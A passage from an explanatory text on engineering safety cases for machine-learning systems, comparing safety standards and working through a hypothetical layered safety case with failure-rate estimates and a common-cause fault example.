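| TR 5469 | Nothing | Failsafes, safe limits, redundancy, robust training | Which methods to use |
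| PAS 8800 | A safety argument for each project | Limits on inputs, design measures, measures during operation | Which strategies the argument relies on |
| UL 4600 | A safety case with evidence for each claim | Any strategy that the evidence supports | Which strategies to use |
| EASA's proposed framework | A declared range, robustness evidence, monitoring, explanations and a workable human role | Opaque models with suitable explanations | Whether the model itself is interpretable |

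### A safety case that uses all four strategies

A safety case makes engineers state what each layer contributes. Burton proposes listing each type of error with its cause, and then the measures against it before and during use. His analysis of pedestrian detection includes these entries, simplified:

| Error | Cause | Measure before use | Measure during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Model generalises poorly | Balanced training data | None |
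| Missed pedestrian | Small changes in the image | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
| False detection | Inputs differ from the training data | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Burton also wants engineers to measure the share of each type of error caught by the safeguards that operate during use, because an overall figure can hide a gap. For example, a monitor that catches 90 percent of all errors may catch none of the misclassifications.

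For the hypothetical model, the main claim could be that the whole service fails critically on no more than 30 inputs in a million, counting the inputs that the model may not handle. The owner excludes snow, uses the failsafe, trains the model to be steadier on hard inputs, and chooses an interpretable fallback. In outline, the case would need to support five further claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
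|---|---|---|
| The model does not operate in snow | Independent tests of the snow detector | Wet snow that looks like rain |
| Elsewhere, it fails on at most 1 in 100 hard inputs and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones | Tests in each condition after the final training | A condition that nobody listed |
| The monitor stops at least half of the remaining hard inputs, including half of those on which the model would fail | Tests on inputs that made the model fail | Retraining that changes which inputs it fails on |
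| The fallback fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of the inputs it receives | A proof or expert review of its rules, and tests on diverted inputs | A surge that exceeds its capacity |
| No shared fault disables several layers | A review of sensors, data and staff, and tests of the whole system | A dirty camera that supplies every layer |

If the first four claims hold at exactly these limits, and the monitor stops no more than 2 percent of ordinary inputs, the expected total is about 25 failures per million, which is about 5 below the main claim's limit. If the monitor stopped none of the hard inputs outside snow, the total would be about 34 and the main claim would be false, so the case depends on the monitor.

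The margin also doesn't allow for a single fault that disables more than one safeguard. If a dirty camera disabled both the snow detector and the monitor on one day in a hundred, and the model failed on 1 percent of inputs on those days, this would add about 100 failures per million inputs. The system could then miss its overall target by a factor of four even if engineers had met every separate target.
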